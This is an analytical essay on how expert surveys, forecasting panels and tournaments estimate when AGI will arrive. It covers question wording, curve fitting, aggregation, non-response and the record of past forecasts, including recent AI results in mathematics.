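The 2016 poll also asked for a single answer. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed 193 Fellows of the AAAI, an American association for AI research. Most Fellows are senior scientists. The question, as given in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni regarded anything over 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he reported that about 92% of the experts did not foresee superintelligence. He presented this as evidence against Bostrom's warnings.

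In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected to that interpretation. They pointed out that Russell had taken part in the poll, had chosen "more than 25 years", and was worried all the same. They also argued that the poll's results agree with those of Müller and Bostrom's survey. The typical most-cited author in that survey gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and superintelligence only a 50% chance of following within another 30 years. Anyone with those views would have had to choose "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll.

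Dafoe and Russell add that Etzioni could just as easily have written a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That headline would also have been misleading, because someone who names a period as their best guess may still think the event might not happen. In reply, Etzioni agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work but defended the poll as unique data. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

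The poll is weak evidence that AGI is centuries away, because "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2845. BioEdge quotes one of the few respondents known to have been more specific as saying "Centuries most likely. But not never." That sounds like a best guess rather than a near-certainty, and the remark was about superintelligence. A researcher could think that machines will never far exceed the best human minds in social skills and still expect them to match an ordinary professional within decades.

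### Two questions, sixty-nine years apart

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest series of such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. The first three surveys produced these dates for a 50% chance, as Grace and colleagues report:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
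| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

HLMI here has the stricter definition, covering every task, so full automation should be possible at about the same time. Yet in all three surveys, full automation was forecast to come more than sixty years later. This doesn't mean that any individual was inconsistent, because in 2023 one random set of 1,714 people answered about HLMI and another set of 774 answered about full automation. Chance differences between groups this large can't explain a gap of 69 years, so the way the questions were asked must have caused most of it.

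The two blocks of questions differed in ways that might have affected the answers. Only people who answered about HLMI were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those who answered about full automation first had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just tried to imagine the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract. This explanation is plausible, but Grace and colleagues did not test it.

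The gap is also much smaller for low probabilities. In the combined forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and full automation had a 10% chance by 2037. The wording mostly affected how far into the future the later part of the forecast extended, which is the part relevant to timelines of centuries.

Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation, which is some reason to trust the HLMI date more. But reaching human level in each specialised area is not quite the same as building one system that can do everything, and progress may be slowest over the last part of the distance.

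Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the number of years until HLMI would be that likely. The other half were given fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probabilities. A 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 years away under the second. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found the same pattern. One possible reason is that people asked for a probability tend to give a cautious, low number for each period, while people asked for a year have to imagine HLMI arriving. The 17-year difference between the wordings is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

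Answers to either wording cannot show how many researchers rule AGI out, because the lowest probability offered was 10% and the longest period was usually 50 years. A respondent who gives HLMI a 0.5% chance by 2226 could not say so directly.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median of more than 1,000 respondents did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. This was slightly later than in the 2023 survey, which had put a 50% chance at about 2050. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis less than two years after the 2024 survey.

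*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Respondents might want this because they expect AGI soon, but they might equally be worried about cyberattacks by much narrower systems, so the result doesn't show when they expect AGI.

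### How three answers become a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability rather than a full forecast from now until 2300, and analysts fill in the rest. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, Adamczewski (2024) notes that fitting a continuous curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgement.

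Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's answers. A gamma curve can rise quickly or slowly, but it always approaches 100%. Even if a respondent thinks HLMI might be impossible, the fitted curve therefore implies that it will eventually arrive. A gamma curve also can't exactly represent a 0% chance of HLMI within 50 years, because it gives every period some chance.

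Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and a 30% chance within 50. Many curves pass exactly through both points, and they disagree widely about what happens over 200 years:

| Curve through both answers | Chance within 200 years |
|---|---|
| Gamma | 86% |
| Log-normal, another standard family | 73% |
| A curve that levels off at 50% | 50% |
| A curve that levels off at 35% | 35% |

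Nothing the researcher has said favours one row over another. Even between the two standard families, the chance that HLMI has not arrived after 200 years nearly doubles, from 14% to 27%. The other two rows describe someone who thinks HLMI will probably come fairly soon if it is possible at all, but who seriously doubts that it is possible. When a published curve extends past the periods respondents considered, its far end is mostly the analyst's assumption.

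A sceptic therefore can't cite the long tail of such a curve as expert evidence for a delay of centuries, nor can anyone cite its steady climb towards 100% as evidence that experts think AGI is inevitable. But whichever curve is used, the researcher in the example doesn't rule HLMI out, since a 30% chance within 50 years is already thirty times too high.

### Combining experts who disagree

Grace and colleagues combine the fitted curves by taking their mean, so the combined chance of HLMI by any given year is the average of the individual chances. Very different patterns of opinion can produce the same average. If the combined curve leaves a 10% chance that HLMI does not exist by 2226, every researcher may have given that outcome 10%, in which case nobody has ruled out HLMI by then. Or nine in ten may be certain that HLMI will exist by 2226, while one in ten has ruled it out.

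Experts in the 2016 survey disagreed widely about when strong AI would arrive. The blog Slate Star Codex noted that several gave it roughly a 100% chance by 2035, while others gave it 20% or less by 2100, even though they had published at the same conferences and knew much the same research. The combined date of 2061 does not reflect the views of either group.

How to combine such views matters most when some of the probabilities are tiny. Suppose 90 experts give AGI a 0.1% chance by 2226 and 10 experts give it 50%. The mean is

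0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509,

or about 5.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the ten dissenters.

Another method averages log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A probability of 0.1% has log-odds of about −6.9, and a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. The average is

0.9 × (−6.9) + 0.1 × 0 ≈ −6.2,

which converts back to a probability of about 0.2%. The median of the hundred answers is 0.1%, which ignores the dissenters completely. So the same hundred experts have ruled AGI out by two methods and have failed to do so by the third.

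The mean makes sense if one of the two camps understands AI correctly and nobody can tell which. If every expert is equally likely to be right, there is a 10% chance that the dissenters are right, and in that case AGI has a 50% chance. Ord and his co-authors reasoned the same way about a single argument that might be flawed. Two dissenters in a hundred would then be enough to raise the total above 1%.

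Averaging log-odds gives more weight to extreme confidence. On that scale, going from 1% down to 0.1% is as large a step as going from 91% down to 50%. That is appropriate if the ninety experts chose 0.1% with care and had good reasons for it. If they wrote 0.1% to mean "very unlikely" and would have been just as happy with 1%, the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of number. With 1% in place of 0.1%, the log-odds result rises from 0.2% to 1.6%, while the mean rises only from 5.1% to 5.9%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace answers criticisms of the surveys and acknowledges the worry that respondents unused to probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Log-odds also break down at the extremes, because a single answer of 0% makes the average 0%, whatever the other 99 experts answer, and a single answer of 100% makes it 100%.

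For small probabilities that people have not thought about carefully, the mean seems the safer choice. The choice matters less for the actual surveys than for the example, because most survey respondents, unlike the majority in the example, are not sceptics. On the most pessimistic reading the data allow, 27 of the 29 most-cited authors give HLMI exactly a 10% chance by about 2210, and the other two give it 0.1%. Averaging the log-odds, which gives the sceptics more influence than the mean does, still yields 7.4%.

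### Who declines to answer

Of the 100 most-cited authors invited to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 29 replied, and the other 71 might have been more sceptical. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of early AI, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and wrote that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was "misguided". People who think the question is confused have a reason to ignore the survey, and their absence would make the results look more favourable to AGI.

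Müller and Bostrom checked for this by sending personal emails to 28 people who had not replied. Three answered. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than that group's median. The third, from the philosophy conference, gave a date for a 90% chance of HLMI that was 169 years later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom say they found no support for the worry about bias, but that the sample was too small for confidence. The 25 people who still did not reply may also be the ones with the strongest objections.

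The AI Impacts surveys are better protected against this problem. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers, paid respondents, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% took part. According to AI Impacts, surveys sent to so many people usually get around 10%. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a larger recent survey, had a response rate of 4%.

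AI Impacts looked up details about many of those who did not respond. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and those who did take part expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others. Correcting for their lower participation would make the forecast slightly earlier. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited.

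Some researchers refuse to respond because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might be about 10% of non-respondents, although Grace thinks the real share is probably lower. Ten per cent of the 85% who did not respond would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If, as an extreme case, all of them believe HLMI will never exist, and everyone else on average gives it a 5% chance of not existing by 2226, including the refusers would raise that average from 5% to about 13%. That difference matters a good deal to anyone studying late dates, but HLMI would still have an 87% chance of existing by 2226. To bring that chance down to 1%, nearly all the non-respondents would have to be certain that HLMI will not exist by then, and most respondents would have to agree with them.

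### Building AI and forecasting it

AI researchers know things that outsiders would struggle to learn without asking them, such as which methods work, which problems no one has managed to solve, and how quickly their own area has progressed. In the 2023 survey, 60% said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their field, and only 17% said the first half.

But Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The arrival of AGI also depends on investment, chip supply, politics and future discoveries, and a specialist in computer vision may know no more about these than anyone else. Müller and Bostrom's respondents seem to have been aware of these limits. On a scale from 0 to 9, they rated their expertise on the survey's questions at 5.85 on average, a little below their 6.26 for technical work in AI.

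Sarma and colleagues raise two further problems. Surveys of AI researchers may contain too many optimists, since people who doubt that a field can succeed are less likely to spend their careers in it. And however much these experts know about AI systems, none of them has a track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can check whether their 10% or 90% estimates are reliable. The forecasts have also changed a lot. The date for full automation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, and then 48 years earlier in a little over a year. New evidence can justify a large revision, but changes this large and fast suggest that the estimates are imprecise and should be treated with caution.

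These weaknesses make it unwise to adopt 2047 as a forecast, but they don't support ruling AGI out, because unreliable forecasts are a reason to widen the range of possible dates, including early ones. The surveys are better evidence of what researchers believe than of what will happen. Grace makes a similar point about the risks of AI. People had often said that nobody working in the field was worried, and even rough guesses from thousands of researchers were enough to disprove this. Likewise, it is wrong to say that experts have ruled out AGI for centuries to come. Some individuals may have, perhaps with good reasons, but they would have to explain why so many colleagues who work on the same systems give it a substantial chance within a few decades.

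## Forecasting panels and tournaments

The researchers surveyed answered alone and earned the same whatever they answered. Organizers of forecasting tournaments and panels try to get more careful answers by choosing forecasters for their expertise or track record, asking for written reasons, returning to the same people over several rounds, and rewarding accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the social scientist Philip Tetlock helps to run, has organised the main forecasting panels and tournaments on AGI. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has sent out monthly questions since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. LEAP also includes superforecasters, most of whom were in the top 2% for accuracy in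 an earlier tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. In the first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Paying for accuracy requires a scoring rule that makes honesty the best policy. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects a penalty of

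0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Answering 100% would raise the expected penalty to 0.30, and answering 50% would raise it to 0.25.

Paying forecasters for accuracy only works if the outcome becomes known while they can still collect the money. For longer questions, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by Tetlock and two co-authors, recommends reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to think hard about 2100, but it also rewards them for guessing the typical opinion. A forecaster with an excellent but unusual reason to rule AGI out would earn more by keeping quiet about it.

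### The tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers to humanity. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes four stages, in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money was for persuading other participants, predicting intermediate events, or guessing other people's forecasts.

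One question asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Only some participants answered it. These were the median answers, with the AI experts also counted among all experts:

| Forecasters | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
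| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

By the 1% convention, the typical superforecaster ruled out AGI, or at least Bostrom's recognition of it, for about the next eight years. The same group gave it a 75% chance by the end of the century. The AI experts' figures deserve little weight because only five experts answered, so each median is one person's answer.

Naming a judge avoids disputes over whether AGI has arrived. There is no agreed test for it, so in 2050 two forecasters could look at the same machine and both say they had been right. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, quote one of the organisers on how badly definitions varied in earlier work on AI risk. Karger and his colleagues spent about six months writing precise definitions. Where no precise definition will do, a judge can still give a yes or no, and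 Bostrom had been writing about human-level AI for more than twenty years.

The drawback is that forecasters have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as the technology. One team listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the possible obstacles, along with slow scientific progress and human extinction. Bostrom might set a higher or lower standard than most people. He was also born in 1973, so he would probably not be alive to affirm an AGI built in 2090, as a literal reading of the question would require.

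The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the Bostrom question among those due to be settled in 2030, the first of the three dates. If Bostrom says yes by then, the AI experts' 9% will look much better than the superforecasters' 1%, although one event can't show which group was better calibrated.

### Four definitions, four futures

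The tournament also asked when a single "advanced AI" system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions well in many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute surveyed participants again using other definitions. The superforecasters' median answers varied widely between definitions.

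| What they were forecasting | Median answer |
|---|---|
| One system that meets the four criteria | 50% by 2060 |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| AGI, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation | 13% by 2070 |
| World output at least 15% above its previous peak within a year | 3.8% by 2070, 3% by 2100 |

The 50% and the 13% don't strictly contradict each other. A system could pass all four tests in 2060 and still be unable to nurse a patient or repair a roof, and a forecaster might expect the remaining work to take many decades. The answers about Bostrom are harder to reconcile with the 13%. In the *TIME* article *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, Henshall (2024) took them to mean even odds of AGI by about 2070, but superforecasters in the later survey gave a 13% chance of AGI by that year. The superforecasters who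 answered the earlier question may have expected Bostrom to be easily convinced. The groups also differed, since 78 superforecasters answered the later survey and at most 32 had answered the question about Bostrom.

Definitions can't explain the last row. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower than the one for 2070. If the same people answered both questions and each of them was consistent, the medians would be in the right order too. At least some superforecasters therefore contradicted themselves. The AI experts did worse, with 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100.

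Hadshar also compares two ways the later survey asked about AGI. About 26% of superforecasters gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by 2072). Among the experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The gap may arise because some people agree with statements they think only fairly likely, though that would be odd for people used to giving exact probabilities. The later survey had no teams and no prizes for accuracy, so the answers may also have been less careful.

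A sceptic could reasonably cite the 13% as evidence that skilled forecasters expected AGI to take a long time, but the figure is far too high to rule AGI out. If the annual chance implied by 13% over those 48 years stayed the same, the chance of AGI arriving by 2226 would be about 45%.

The forecasts are also old. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, points out that the tournament came before ChatGPT and that the superforecasters had little expertise in AI. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Its definition was closer to the four tests than to the replacement of all labour, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the answers about Bostrom. The two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of thirty for 2030 but hardly at all for 2100.

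A later study found the same long-run agreement that advanced AI is likely, even among people who disagreed sharply about its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports the views of 22 forecasters and experts who were divided over the threat from AI. The concerned group put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Yet the sceptics saw a 90% chance that AI exceeding human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains would exist by 2100, and the concerned group saw an 88% chance.

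Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate in the 2022 tournament barely moved either side's views on the risks. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' answers became 42% less spread out, while the spread among the five AI experts tripled. Convergence within a group might mean that its members had found the best arguments or that they had copied one another.

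### What LEAP's experts expect

LEAP's eighth round, in April and May 2026, provides newer forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
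- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This definition is stricter about skill than most and more lenient about cost. It excludes physical work and machines that a laboratory keeps to itself. A footnote in the same announcement instead describes the target as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could be better than nine professionals in ten and still not meet that definition.

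The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists. It then asked in what year they would agree, assuming they did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement. Assuming agreement, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

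It would be wrong to shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050". The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that no such agreement occurs this century. Multiplying the two figures suggests a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, but even that isn't a forecast that anyone need have made, because each published number is a separate median. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Panelist | Chance of agreement before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
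|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **16%** |

Multiplying the medians in the first two columns gives 40%, but the median overall chance is 16%. Separate medians don't show which answers came from the same panelist. Seeing that would require each panelist's full set of answers.

As with the surveys, the median does not show how many panelists have ruled AGI out, and LEAP's panelists disagree substantially. Across questions in the first three rounds that let forecasters express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to differences between people and 49% to each person's own uncertainty.

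Unlike a single survey, LEAP can track how the same people's views change. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in who responded can't explain these increases, because the same people answered both times. Three-quarters of the participants changed their rating by no more than one point.

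### Predicting a verdict

A question about what a panel will say has much the same advantages and problems as a question about Bostrom. Forecasters have to allow for the panel's mistakes, much as Ord and colleagues allowed for flaws in an argument.

Suppose a panelist thinks that the panel would recognise a real AGI in time with 90% probability, and would wrongly declare one with 5% probability if none existed. An answer of 80% then implies an 88% chance of AGI itself. The same assumptions have a much larger effect on a sceptic. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance should answer

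0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 ≈ 0.06,

or 6%. A person who has ruled AGI out can therefore honestly give an answer that looks as if they haven't, because a panel is more likely to make a mistake than the machine is to exist.

The dates have a similar problem. If AGI arrives in 2044 and experts argue about it for six years, the correct forecast of when the panel will decide that AGI has arrived is 2050. Such a dispute is plausible, since Huang and Brockman have already declared that AGI has arrived and many researchers disagree. It is also unclear who would give the verdict in 2090. The institute has committed to running LEAP for at least three years, and few of the panel's present members will be alive in 2090.

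Still, if the institute asked panelists only for their own probability of AGI, it would have to decide whether AGI existed before it could score the answers. A majority of several hundred specialists is also less likely than one philosopher to have an eccentric standard. Asking both questions would help, because the gap between a person's two answers would show how much they trust the panel.

LEAP's first round showed how easily such questions can be misread. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues originally reported these figures as the chances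 that the world would most closely match each scenario.

Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Likewise, suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it otherwise. The expected share is

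0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%.

The best answer is 30% under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalises squared errors, but would be 15% under a rule that penalised absolute errors. Neither figure is the panelist's own probability, 20%. Some participants probably gave their own probability instead, as at least one superforecaster later admitted doing, so the 23% mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

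The critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and there was no slower option. The institute replied that it had asked for the closest match, so "slow" covered every slower future, and agreed to make this clearer when presenting the results. It also rewrote the disputed sentence to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking for forecasts of the panel's vote because they can be scored in 2030, and noted that the report's main findings rested on many other questions. The 2026 AGI question avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities because it is about the probability of a majority, not its size.

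## How past forecasts have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until its date has passed or AGI exists. By most definitions AGI does not exist yet, so every forecast whose date has passed, including promises of AGI by 1985, was too early, and none can yet have turned out too late. Nobody can refute a claim that AGI is at least two centuries away until someone builds it, so a fair test of such dismissals has to use other technologies, or smaller steps in AI for which forecasters gave dates.

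### Dates that came and went

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. The deadlines in all three forecasts passed decades ago.

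Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced 95 published predictions of when AI would arrive to a single date each and compared how far ahead those dates were. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, no matter when the prediction was made. They also reported that experts contradicted each other considerably, and that expert predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed.

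The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. As AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, the published data never recorded who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. It applied to 62 predictions, and the study seems to have counted these as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Some people, including Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. Armstrong then compared the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

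| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are very sparse, but the groups seem to differ. AGI researchers were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years ahead. More than a fifth of the predictions were over 75 years ahead (last column). None of those could have failed by 2012, when the field was less than 75 years old, and all the failures in the collection came from people who had given nearer dates.

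Published predictions are also a skewed sample of what researchers thought. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. When the computer scientist Donald Michie polled several dozen colleagues in the early 1970s, most correctly did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but histories of AI usually quote Simon and Minsky.

### Rutherford and the chain reaction

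The best-known failed dismissal comes from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms at a meeting in Leicester. *The Times* reported the next day that he had said anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The fuller report shows that his claim was more careful than that word suggests. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. He acknowledged that a single collision might release more energy than the proton had supplied, but nearly all the protons missed, so on average the process used more energy than it produced.

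The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in London, read the report and it annoyed him. By his own account, he was crossing a street when he realised that neutrons, unlike protons, could sustain a chain reaction. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would set off two more. Popular accounts place this on the morning after the speech, but Szilard's recollections leave the exact day uncertain. He applied for a patent in 1934, before he knew of a suitable element. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits, and the first reactor ran in Chicago four years later.

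Rutherford was right about the method he described but, at least as the newspapers reported it, he wrongly generalised from that method to all of them. Anyone who argues that AGI is impossible risks the same mistake if they rule out one method, such as learning by imitation, and assume that no other could work.

Stories like this can't show how often confident dismissals fail, because people rarely remember the correct ones. Hardly anyone quotes the engineers who correctly doubted in the 1950s that people would ever drive nuclear-powered cars. Suppose that experts dismiss 1,000 ideas, and that each dismissal has a 1% chance of being wrong. About ten will fail, and a reader who knows only those ten a century later will think that experts have terrible judgement, even though their confidence was exactly right.

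Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) studied several well-known predictions in detail in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and found that experts were generally overconfident. They may well be right, but famous predictions can't establish how common overconfidence is, because people remember predictions for being strikingly right or wrong.

### Scores from the 2022 tournament

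Forecasting tournaments largely avoid this bias, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three concerned scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students, at which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

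| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected companies to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did, and green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

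The Forecasting Research Institute also compared forecasters' accuracy with their views about the long-term risks to humanity, and every correlation was close to zero. So the superforecasters' poor results on AI tests are weak evidence against their views about 2100, just as good results would have been weak evidence in favour.

### Mathematics in 2026

Later forecasts of AI's mathematical ability were also too low. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Murphy and colleagues report that in the summer of 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030, and only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. According to Todd, AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

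Some of that jump may come from changes to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A system that solves a faulty problem correctly may get no credit, so repairs can raise scores without any improvement in AI, and the two scores are not strictly comparable. Still, a system scored 94% on the repaired set more than three years before the typical expert expected a score of 75%.

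Unsolved problems are a better test because their answers can't be in the training data. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help solve it. The experts gave 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Their median for 2040 was 60%, but a quarter gave less than 30%.

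In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that another OpenAI model solved a Millennium problem in September by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. OpenAI released 706 further results in October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054.

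Forecasters still underestimated progress after they had seen most of this. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

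In the Riemann case, forecasters may have underestimated people as well as AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. If it is correct, the problem was close to being solved without AI, and part of the forecasting error was about mathematics rather than AI. The same caveat doesn't apply to the hundreds of other results.

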